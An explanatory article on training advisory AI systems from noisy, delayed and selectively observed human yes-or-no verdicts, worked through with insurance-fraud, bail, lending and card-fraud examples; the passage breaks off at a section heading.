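# Learning from noisy and delayed yes-or-no human verdicts in AI systems that advise on high-stakes decisions

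## Yes-or-no verdicts, outcomes and the ways they differ

Advisory AI systems make recommendations to a person, who then decides. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to catch sepsis early, schools to find pupils likely to drop out, and benefit offices to look for fraud. Many of these systems learn from people's yes-or-no judgements. Some of those judgements are wrong, and the facts that would reveal the errors may emerge months later or never. People may also have been answering a slightly different question from the one that matters. Epidemiologists were working on how to learn from this kind of data before machine learning researchers were.

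These systems are widely used, with mixed results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts consult risk assessment tools. They also cite an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

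Liu and colleagues describe how such a system gets its data. The model makes a prediction, a person rules on the case, and an outcome may follow. The organisation stores the rulings and any outcomes it learns of, and developers use them to build the next model. This cycle can be slow. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", argues that systems which keep learning from human feedback are far from deployment in consequential settings, and that deployed systems apply a model whose training is already over. That is a fair point about speed, but occasional retraining is enough to complete the cycle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says that a feedback loop exists when the decision affects which data become available for later training.

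A verdict is a yes-or-no judgement a person gives on a case or on an AI system's output. An outcome is what happened afterwards, such as a missed court date or a cancer. The label is the value developers train the model to predict, and it may be a verdict, an outcome or a mixture. A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the thing the decision is about, such as an arrest record used in place of crime.

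### One thousand cases

Suppose an office checks 1,000 insurance claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The operator, who rules on the claims, misses 20% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. The noise rates are then μ = 0.2, the chance that a true yes is recorded as a no, and ν = 0.1, the chance that a true no is recorded as a yes.

| | Truly fraudulent | Truly honest | Total |
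|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict yes | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Verdict no | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The operator says yes to 170 claims and is right about 80 of them, or 47%. A model trained to copy these verdicts perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, even though 90 of its 170 flags would be wrong. A model that flagged exactly the 100 fraudulent claims would score only 89%, because it would disagree with the operator on 110 claims, so the test would rank the worse model higher. Accuracy against the truth is also a poor guide here, because the copying model would be right about 890 claims, while a rule that never flagged anything would be right about 900.

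### Working back from verdicts to the truth

If the office knows its noise rates it can undo part of the damage. A yes verdict arises in two ways, from a fraudulent claim that the operator catches or an honest one that the operator wrongly flags. Adding the two and rearranging gives

P(verdict yes) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(true yes) + ν.

With the office's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1, which is the observed 17%. Rearranging the equation gives (0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7, which is the true 10%.

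Epidemiologists call this inversion the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it in terms of sensitivity (1 − μ) and specificity (1 − ν). The formula divides by zero when μ and ν add up to 1. For example, an operator who flags 30% of fraudulent claims and 30% of honest ones produces 30% yes verdicts however much fraud there is, so the count carries no information about fraud. Applying the same identity to each case also gives a corrected loss for training a model on noisy verdicts.

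A corrected estimate can depend heavily on the noise rates. Edwards and colleagues analyzed data from 225 pregnant women in an East African health study, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, and most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

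### When the noise rates are unknown or uneven

Most offices have no validation study. Suppose the insurer sees its 17% of yes verdicts, correctly believes that μ is 0.2, and has to guess ν. A guess of 0.05 gives a fraud rate of 16%, and a guess of 0.15 gives 3%. A guess of 0.2 gives minus 5%, which is impossible, so the insurer can rule it out. But it cannot tell from the verdicts which of the possible values is right.

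Knowing the average error rates isn't enough for the office if the rates differ from case to case. The same 1,000 claims could be a mix of clear and hard files, with the operator making most of the mistakes on the hard ones. The totals would still be 20 missed and 90 wrongly flagged, so the average rates would still be 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Clear files | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 550 | 450 |
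| Truly fraudulent | 50 | 50 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 5 | 15 |
| Honest but flagged | 10 | 80 |
| Yes verdicts | 55 | 115 |
| Fraud estimated from the average rates | 0 | 100 |

The correction gives the right total amount of fraud but the wrong amount for each group of files. It estimates no fraud in the clear files and twice the real amount in the hard ones. A model that has to score individual claims needs accurate estimates for each group.

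Researchers distinguish three kinds of noise: one error rate for all cases, separate fixed rates for true yeses and true noes, and rates that vary with the case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of case-dependent noise, since difficult images attract more errors. For learning to work, it requires the two error rates, μ and ν, to sum to less than 1 in every case, so that the verdict is somewhat informative even on the hardest image.

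That condition alone isn't enough to recover the truth. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, studied what happens when developers fit a model to noisy labels whose error rates vary by case. They proved an upper limit on the extra error. Part of it vanishes as data accumulate, and the rest remains in proportion to the noise. This limit is loose, permitting up to 90 percentage points of extra error for noise like the insurer's. Their lower limit matters more. For some distributions, no method given only noisy labels can remove an error proportional to the average noise rate. Im and Grigas conclude that learning needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the same difficulty in *CleanRM*, a method for training on noisy human feedback, and assume access to a small set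 of clean judgements.

These are worst-case results, and a model fitted to the verdicts can often still rank claims correctly. With fixed error rates, the identity describes a rising straight line, so a claim that is more likely to be fraudulent is always more likely to get a yes verdict. The model's probabilities are still off, and the cut-off moves. In the insurer's case, a yes verdict becomes more likely than a no only when the true chance of fraud passes 57%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proved that the ranking also stays correct under a broad range of case-dependent noise.

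Some errors in verdicts change the order in which cases rank. In the divided office, a clear file with a 20% chance of fraud draws a yes verdict about 20% of the time, while a hard file with a 5% chance of fraud draws one about 22% of the time. A model trained on those verdicts would send the investigator to the wrong file first. The same reversal can happen between groups of people, where it is harder to detect. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a gap between two groups comes from biased labels or from a real difference. Finding out may take a dedicated study.

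### Outcomes that come late, or only after a yes

The office may not be able to replace verdicts with outcomes in training, because it may learn the outcomes of only some claims. Suppose that investigators examine only flagged claims, and that only an investigation can establish fraud. The office then learns the truth about 170 claims, of which 80 are fraudulent and 90 are honest. Its records don't show that the operator passed another 20 fraudulent claims. The office can calculate that 47% of its flags were right, but it can't calculate μ, because it doesn't know how many claims were fraudulent. Based on its records, the total could be anywhere from 80 to 910.

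Researchers call data "selective labels" when a person's decision determines whether the outcome is ever observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, repayment records showed which was right, but there were no such records for loans the officer had refused and the model would have approved. The company could therefore use the data to test stricter lending but not more generous lending, and extending credit to more people was one of the things at stake. Statisticians have methods for putting limits on the unobserved outcomes, and they developed many of these methods in work on bail decisions.

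Developers often fill the gap by treating "no outcome recorded" as "no". For the insurer, this turns the 20 missed frauds into 20 training examples of honest claims. The model then learns to miss the same kinds of fraud as the operator, and the labels look like facts even though they reflect one person's opinion.

A random audit avoids this problem by checking cases drawn with a known probability, regardless of the model's output or the operator's decision. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates labels that depend on the system's own prediction from labels obtained by reviewing a random fraction of cases on a fixed budget. If the insurer investigated one in ten of its 830 passed claims, it would expect to find two of the 20 missed frauds, and could multiply by ten to estimate the total. With so few frauds expected in the sample, the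 estimate would be unreliable, and about one such audit in eight would find none.

Even a flagged claim may take months to resolve. Label delay is the time between a decision and its outcome. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) defines it as a gap Δ of zero or more between a case's arrival and the availability of its true label, during which the case waits in a queue. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats a label that never arrives as an infinite delay.

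Delay causes errors when a dataset is frozen before all the outcomes are known. If half of the insurer's 80 caught frauds take more than a month to prove, a dataset frozen after a month shows only 40 frauds in 1,000 claims, and the outcome label now has its own miss rate. An outcome that has not yet appeared still provides some information. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a mathematical study of labels cut off by a fixed observation window, gives the example of a patient whose biomarker is less likely ever to cross a threshold if it has not done so by the third month. Waiting for every label is also risky. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that changes in the incoming cases are most likely to go unnoticed during the wait, when nobody can yet compare predictions with results.

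### Verdicts given after the machine's advice

So far the operator has ruled alone, but in a deployed system the operator usually sees the recommendation first and gives an advice-influenced verdict. If the insurer's copying model goes live and a tired operator accepts everything it suggests, the next batch of verdicts will agree with the model perfectly, but its flags will still be right 47% of the time. High agreement would then reflect the operator's habits and provide no evidence about fraud.

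Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, ran an experiment that shows how this can distort an evaluation. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once without help and once with a deliberately imperfect AI model. In the assisted session, each student recorded a diagnosis, saw the model's answer, and then confirmed or changed the diagnosis. Measured against the labels in the public image collection, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with assistance, a statistically significant gain. But the model had learned from labels in the same collection. Where a label was wrong and the model had learned the error, students were marked correct for following the model and wrong for rejecting its answer.

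A panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images independently. They found that 23 of the 50 could not be classified either way. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without assistance and 80.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment is small, its subjects had no medical training, and the panel's members agreed with one another only modestly, so Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was right and the collection wrong. Still, the measured benefit of the advice depended on whose labels were used to score the answers, which is enough to cause concern.

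Advice can also shift a verdict without being accepted. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared physicians' treatment choices with the plans an AI system had mentioned. It found signs of an indirect influence, which it calls "advice adaptation", and no significant change in the quality of the decisions. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations wouldn't show this influence, so developers can't remove it from their data just by discarding the verdicts where the doctor clicked "accept".

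### A causal map of the problem

These faults are of different kinds and need different remedies. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) sort them in *Ground(less) Truth* using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. X is the recorded information that the model uses, and Z is what the person can see but the model can't. D is the decision, Y* is what the decision-maker cares about, and Y is the recorded proxy that the model predicts instead. X and Z both affect the decision, and in many settings the decision in turn affects Y* and Y.

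Whether that last arrow exists makes a large difference. When someone estimates the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, the estimate doesn't alter the meal, and only measurement error can come between the label and the target. When a judge detains a defendant or a doctor treats a patient, the decision changes what happens next, and the other four items on the list come into play:

- Outcome measurement error: the proxy differs systematically from the target. Re-arrest stands in for reoffending, but police don't arrest everyone who offends.
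- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome. A struggling pupil gets a tutor and passes, and the record makes the pupil look as though there had never been a risk.
- Selective labels: the outcome appears under only one of the possible decisions. Nobody can default on a loan that the bank refused.
- Selection bias: past decisions depended on who the person was. If courts rarely released members of one group, the data hold few outcomes for that group, and the model does worse on it.
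- Confounding: something the model can't see influenced both the decision and the outcome. A physician treats a patient because of a heart trace that never reached the dataset, and the same heart condition affects how the patient fares.

A stored ruling can be either a decision, D, or a proxy, Y. A judge's order is a decision, whereas a moderator's rating of a comment as toxic is a proxy for toxicity. Developers who train a model to reproduce judges' orders treat D as though it were Y, so the model learns what judges decide, which may not have been the best decision.

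The faults also combine. The best-known case is a health programme that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-analysed the data and found that the proxy's noise rates depended on the enrolment decision. Among patients outside the programme, μ was 0.39 and ν was 0.37, compared with 0.13 and 0.64 among those enrolled. Closer supervision plausibly explains the difference, since enrolled patients run up costs whether or not they are very ill. The two rates have nearly the same sum in each group, so the proxy is about equally informative in both, but a correction based on the unenrolled patients would badly overstate need among the enrolled.

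None of this shows up in an accuracy score, because Y* is missing from the data. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend several indirect checks. One is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries remain. The insurer's copying model predicts the operator's verdicts perfectly, but it still leaves 90 honest people under investigation and 20 frauds paid out. The same researchers reviewed 72 laboratory experiments on people making decisions with AI help, and 66 of them assumed that proxy and target were identical, that person and model saw the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Their framework leaves out settings that unfold over time, so it doesn't cover label delay.

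### Why organisations use verdicts at all

Despite these drawbacks, there are reasons to train on verdicts. A verdict is available as soon as the person has ruled, while an outcome may take months. Verdicts also cover more cases, and the insurer has one for all 1,000 claims but outcomes for only 170. They also take less effort to collect, which matters particularly for products with many users. Pan and colleagues observe that people like or click on single answers in the course of ordinary use, while comparing several answers takes extra effort.

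Verdicts can also reflect knowledge that the records lack. A physician may have a test result that came in minutes ago, and a social worker may have heard something by phone that no form records. D'Amour calls such things "intangibles". A model trained on the verdicts can learn some of this knowledge indirectly, to the extent that it correlates with what the records contain. This hidden knowledge is also the Z of the causal diagram, and it causes confounding where decisions change outcomes. Suppose a loan officer turned down the applicants who seemed evasive in the interview. Those who got loans were then safer than their paperwork suggests, and a model that learns from their repayments will be too optimistic about everyone else with the same paperwork.

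## Bail decisions, whose outcomes appear only after release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge may release the person on a promise to return or ask for money as security. *Psychological AI* points out that people who can't afford the money often end up in jail. Either way, the judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would come back to court and whether they would commit another crime.

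The judge gives a verdict at the hearing, but the outcome takes months to appear. If the defendant stays in jail, it never appears, because a person in jail cannot skip court. This is why researchers so often use bail as their example of selective labels.

Many courts give the judge a risk score. One commercial tool, COMPAS, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and courts have consulted it about more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes the best-known dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica journalists found that it made errors about equally often for black and white defendants but, among people who were not re-arrested, was more likely to put black defendants in the high-risk category.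 The center then set out to run a similar analysis on 175,000 New York City defendants. All such comparisons rely on re-arrest records, which show how people behave only while they are free.

A tool's advice also affects which outcomes its developers later see. Albright studied Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when judges who already had risk predictions began to receive recommendations as well. The recommendations had an effect on bail decisions separate from that of the predictions. A person's conduct after release enters the data only if the judge releases them, so a recommendation that changes the judge's decision also changes what the data include.

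### What the judge sees and the data omit

Suppose a court hears 200 defendants whose records are identical in the data a risk tool uses. In 100 cases, a relative comes to the hearing and offers the defendant a place to stay, and 10% of these defendants would miss their court date if released. The other 100 have nobody with them, and 50% would miss it. The judge notices the relatives, but the court's database does not record them. The judge releases 90 people from the first group and 10 from the second.

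Of the 100 people released, 14 miss court, nine from the first group and five from the second. A model trained on these outcomes assigns a 14% risk to everyone with this record, but the true rate across all 200 people is 30%. If the court trusted the model and released all 200, it would expect 28 people to miss court, but 60 would.

Testing the model on new cases from the same court won't expose the error, because the judge will have chosen which defendants to release in the same way. Again, 14% of those released will miss court, and the model will look perfectly calibrated. More data from the same court won't help either, because the larger sample would be no more representative.

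Judges who treat one group harshly can also make a model too lenient toward that group. If judges release members of the group only when they seem exceptionally safe, those people will do better than others with the same paperwork. A model trained on their outcomes will then understate the risk for the whole group.

How much this matters depends on how well judges use what they see. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) found that, apart from the lowest-risk defendants, release had little to do with estimated flight risk. Judges released about half of the young defendants who had missed four or more court dates, and roughly the same share of older defendants who had missed one. The judges may have been responding to something important that the records left out. But some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, which suggests that release depended a lot on which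 judge heard the case.

A different argument is that, at least for violent crime, knowing the missing outcomes would not make the tools reliable. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a tool flags people who would commit violence divided by the rate at which it flags people who wouldn't. If 3% of defendants would be violent, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 before a flagged defendant is as likely as not to be violent. The paper puts real tools between 2 and 6. Judges tend to detain the most dangerous people, so the true rate of violence may be higher than the rate among those released. But even if the rate were twice as high, at 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16, and a flag from a tool with a ratio of 6 would be right about 28% of the time.

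That point is strong for rare violence but weaker for missed court dates, which are much more common. The paper also claims that re-arrest rates among released defendants estimate exactly the quantity the judge needs, which is the chance that this person will be violent if released. The equivalent claim is false in the example of the 200 defendants, because the people released differ from the people detained in a way that the judge can see but the data don't show.

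### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction to deal with the missing outcomes. It relies on differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases many people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, so the court knows how those people behaved. The data therefore show what would have happened if the lenient judge had released fewer people, though not what would have happened if that judge had released more.

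Take a lenient judge who heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, 90 of whom missed court. A stricter judge in the same courthouse also heard 1,000 cases but released only 800, of whom 72 missed court. To test a model against the stricter judge, researchers would do the following:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows all their outcomes.
2. Rank them by the model's risk score.
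3. Remove the 100 with the highest scores, leaving 800, the number the stricter judge released.
4. Count the missed appearances among those 800 and compare them with the stricter judge's 72.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 people removed had in fact missed court. That leaves 60 missed appearances.

| | Released, of 1,000 | Missed court | Share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 | 10% |
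| Lenient judge, after the model's cut | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 72 | 9% |

The model beats the stricter judge at the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison was observed. The stricter judge could also use information from the courtroom that the model didn't have, so the comparison includes any benefit the judge gained from it.

It works only if the two judges hear comparable cases. Assignment is effectively random if the rota is unrelated to who gets arrested on a given day, so courts don't have to draw judges by lottery. But if the lenient judge sat on the days reserved for minor charges, the 7.5% might only reflect how people facing minor charges behave.

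The judges' release rates must also differ a lot. In this example, the test can assess release rates only up to 90%, because the most lenient judge released 90% of defendants. The test also needs many cases, because with 1,000 per judge, a gap of 12 missed appearances could easily arise by chance.

Another limitation of contraction is that the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout, including any whom the model would have released. Contraction therefore tests the lenient judge's detentions plus 100 more that the model chose. This is nearly the same as testing the model alone if the model and the judge agree about who is most dangerous, but if they disagree, the model's own policy would release people whose outcomes nobody has seen.

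### The New York City study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to New York City cases heard between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict missed court dates from the written information judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal history, but left out race, ethnicity and gender. Missed court dates were the natural target because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

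One of their findings relies only on observed outcomes. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers then used differences in leniency between judges to see whom the strict judges chose for their extra detentions. Strict judges detained people from across the risk range rather than starting with the riskiest. A model could have cut missed appearances by the same amount with roughly half as many extra detentions.

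To estimate the effect of letting the model alone rank defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues needed outcomes for jailed defendants whom the model would release. They imputed these from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. With these, they estimated that the city could have cut failures to appear, which they call crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The city couldn't have had both in full, because they are alternative uses of the same improvement. Judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants, so the second option would have freed about 11 of them.

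Imputation assumes that jailed and released defendants with matching records would behave alike if released. This assumption can fail, as in the example of defendants with and without relatives in court. If the judges were good at spotting dangers that the records don't show, the headline figures overstate the model's gain. Comparing lenient and strict judges doesn't require that assumption and also favours the model, so some of the gain is probably real.

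### Whether the judges were mistaken or wanted something else

A judge who releases a risky defendant may know that the person might not come back, but think that keeping a job or caring for a child matters more. Anyone who counted only missed court dates would then see the judge as a poor forecaster. To address this objection, Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the other things judges might care about, limited to those they could measure. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the city could have achieved the gains while also reducing racial disparities.

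UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the same data using a method that the economist Ashesh Rambachan had developed to distinguish mistakes from preferences and private information. The method starts from a judge who forecasts accurately, weighs the costs in any way they like, and detains everyone whose risk is above some cut-off. Even if this judge knows things that the data omit, the people they detain should be at least as risky, on average, as the people they release, whichever groups one compares.

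Comparing judges can show whether a judge applies a single risk cut-off, even though detained defendants have no outcomes. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with short records, and three of the 60 miss court. A lenient judge, hearing similar defendants, releases 95 of every 100, and seven miss court. Even if all five of the lenient judge's detainees would have missed court, the total is at most 12 in 100. So at most nine of the strict judge's 40 detainees, or about 23%, would have missed court. If the strict judge also releases defendants with long records, and half of them miss court, no single cut-off fits both choices, and no amount of private information can explain them.

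The judge might still have a reason to treat long and short records differently for their own sake, so the researcher must decide in advance which features may affect a judge's aims. If every feature is allowed to, almost any pattern of decisions is defensible and the test can't find a mistake. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and found that the decisions of at least 32% of New York City judges were inconsistent with any such rational choice. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect. Rambachan also cautioned that fully replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily produce better results.

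These studies estimate what a model could do if the court followed it, not whether judges decide better when they see its advice. D'Amour discusses a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that tested the latter with a trial in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Randomisation makes up for some of the missing outcomes because each half should contain about the same number of people who would return to court if released. If the judge releases 700 such people without the advice and 710 with it, the advice has prevented ten unnecessary detentions, though the number that remain is unknown.

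Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool's score would have made them less accurate. The tool used a simple points score, and the New York model might have done better. But the trial tested a tool that courts use, and its results do not support the idea that gains in a simulation will carry over to a courtroom.

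### Judge assignment as an instrument

Contraction tests a finished model. To train a better one, developers need to estimate the risk for each type of defendant, including those whom judges usually detain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when the data contain enough information to estimate these risks. It treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

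This imposes three conditions. The judges must differ in how often they release similar people. Cases must be assigned to judges independently of their hidden features. And the judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. Chen and colleagues treat the third condition as automatically met, since in their set-up the decision only reveals an outcome that is already fixed. In real bail hearings, however, a judge who releases someone may also order supervision or set a sum of money that the defendant stands to lose, and either could change whether the person returns to court.

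Given these conditions and one more, the risk for defendants with a given record X is

P(miss court | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where D is 1 for release, Y is 1 for a missed court date, Z is the judge and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges who hear equal numbers of cases, the formula is just the difference in missed appearances divided by the difference in releases. In the contraction example that gives (90 − 72) / (900 − 800), or 18%.

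If the stricter judge releases nobody whom the lenient judge would detain, there are 100 people whom the lenient judge would release and the stricter judge would detain. Economists call these 100 people the marginal defendants, and the 18% is the share of them who would miss court. The 100 people the model chose to detain included 30 who missed court, 12 more than the 18 among the marginal defendants, which accounts for the model's advantage.

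The extra condition is that, among people with the same record, the gap between the judges' release rates must be unrelated to the hidden part of the risk. Marginal defendants would then be no riskier than anyone else with that record, and the 18% would apply to everybody. That implies 180 missed appearances among the 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge saw 90 among the 900 people released, so the other 90 would have to come from the 100 people detained. The judge would have to be right about 90% of the people detained, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

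Another approach is to extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Missed appearances rose from 72 to 90 as releases rose from 800 to 900, so a straight line gives 108 at 1,000 releases, or 10.8%. This estimate is more plausible, but it assumes that the last 100 people are no riskier than the 100 before them.

Without either assumption, the data still restrict the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 90 missed court after being released, so at least 90 would miss it if everyone were released. At most 190 would, if all 100 detainees missed it too. The true rate is therefore between 9% and 19%, a range that includes both exact answers, 10.8% and 18%. The stricter judge's records alone give a wider range, from 7.2% to 27.2%. In general, the more people the most lenient judge releases, the narrower the range. For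 a type of defendant whom every judge detains, it runs from 0 to 100%, though *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from the experts' agreement in such cases.

Chen and colleagues then train a model to limit the worst error that the range allows. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model predicts a missed court date when the midpoint of the range is above 50%. If the risk for some type of defendant could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, the midpoint is 45% and the model predicts that they will return. This rule is cautious about prediction errors, but it doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. A court may regard an unnecessary detention as far worse than a missed hearing, or the reverse.

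### Accuracy and fairness with outcomes missing

Missing outcomes also make it harder for a regulator to judge whether a tool is unfair. Under American employment law, for example, an employer can't keep a selection procedure that disadvantages one group if another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate purposes with less discriminatory effect. Deciding whether such an alternative exists means comparing the tool with every other rule that could have replaced it, and the same outcomes are missing from every comparison.

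Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this comparison in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They describe each rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by how differently it treats the groups. A rule is on their frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. A tool that isn't on the frontier could be replaced by one that is more accurate, fairer or both, without doing worse on any measure.

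When fairness means releasing both groups at the same rate, it can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Only the error rates are uncertain, and sometimes that uncertainty doesn't change which rule is more accurate. Suppose judges release 95% of some type of defendant, and 5% of those released miss court. Even if every detained defendant would have missed court, the rate for the whole type would be below 10%, so a rule that detains all of them makes more errors than one that releases them all. Liu, Molinari and Velez extend this kind of reasoning to whole rules. They give a test for whether any possible set of missing outcomes could put the existing tool on the fairness-accuracy frontier. If none could, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

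They also show how to estimate the frontier exactly, with confidence sets that allow for sampling error, if outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features. The defendants with relatives in court violate that assumption, so the results that don't rely on it are more useful for bail. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its empirical applications are still under development. It shows what an auditor could prove in principle, but there is no evidence yet on how often real court data would be informative enough to prove it.

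### Lenders can accept applicants at random

A bank sees repayment only from applicants it approves, just as a court sees outcomes only for defendants it releases. But the bank can approve a small random sample of all applicants, including people it would normally reject, and wait to see who repays. This mostly costs money, although borrowers who default suffer too. Releasing or jailing people at random to improve a court's data would be much harder to defend.

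Most lenders instead use reject inference, in which they guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add those guesses to the training data. The crudest version counts every rejected applicant as a default. Another version scores them with the existing model and trains the next model on those scores, which tends to preserve the existing model's errors. Without a random sample, a lender cannot directly check whether the guesses were accurate.

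*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer credit, used such a sample. The lender had granted loans to just under 2,000 applicants without screening them. About two-thirds of these borrowers defaulted, compared with about two-fifths of those accepted through the usual screening. A test on only the screened borrowers would therefore have badly misrepresented the people who apply.

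The researchers used the random sample to judge two remedies. The first, a careful form of reject inference, assigns guessed labels to only some of the rejected applicants. It improved the model's predictions modestly. The second changes only how the lender evaluates its models, by averaging over the possible repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. It was more valuable than the first, and using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

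## Card-fraud alerts, with quick verdicts and late outcomes

A card issuer usually finds out about the frauds it missed, because cardholders notice payments they didn't make and complain, whereas a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Investigators give verdicts on the few most suspicious transactions almost at once, and labels for the many others arrive over the following days and weeks. The issuer has to train its system on both.

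### From payment to dispute

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the path of a transaction, based on the system that their industrial partner ran:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Fixed rules block payments that are plainly fraudulent. The rest go through.
3. The system adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase. Handwritten rules and a trained model then score the transaction.
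4. The highest-scoring transactions go to investigators as alerts.
5. An investigator phones the cardholder and records a verdict of fraudulent or genuine. If it was fraud, the company blocks the card, and the investigator usually checks the card's other recent transactions too.
6. Cardholders who later find payments they didn't make dispute them. Some people read their statements more often than others, and the paperwork adds further delay.
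7. After a set period, the company records every undisputed transaction as genuine.

The investigator's verdict is more reliable than most verdicts in this field, because the cardholder normally knows whether they made the purchase. The label in step 7 is less reliable, because nobody has checked the transaction. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder miss enters the training data as a genuine purchase and stays there.

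### Why the two sets of labels differ

The larger of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' two datasets has about 185,000 transactions a day, about 440 of them fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The verdicts therefore cover a tiny part of the day's transactions, selected by the model. Most alerts from a good model are frauds, but only 0.24% of all transactions are.

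The late labels cover every transaction, but they are old by the time they arrive. Fraudsters may have changed their methods by then, and customers their habits, for example during holidays. Researchers call such changes concept drift. A model trained only on late labels learns what fraud looked like a week or a month ago. Training only on verdicts teaches the model to separate frauds from genuine purchases that look like frauds, but the training data then includes few of the ordinary purchases that make up most of the traffic.

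In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study fraud detection with labels that arrive in this way. Most earlier work had assumed that the true label of every transaction was available almost immediately. In their set-up, the model ranks each day's transactions by estimated probability of fraud, and investigators check the k highest. The labels of all that day's transactions arrive together δ days later. In reality alerts go out continuously and disputes arrive over time, but the simplified version keeps the selection of transactions to check and the delay in labels.

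They measured success by alert precision, the share of the k alerts that are frauds. Investigators care about this figure because they can check only a few alerts and may start ignoring a system that raises too many false ones. It is also available quickly. If investigators check 100 cards and find that 40 have been used fraudulently, the company knows that evening that precision was 40%. If only 50 cards were used fraudulently that day, the system did well, catching 80% of them, but the company can't calculate that percentage until the disputes have come in.

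### Two models, trained separately and averaged

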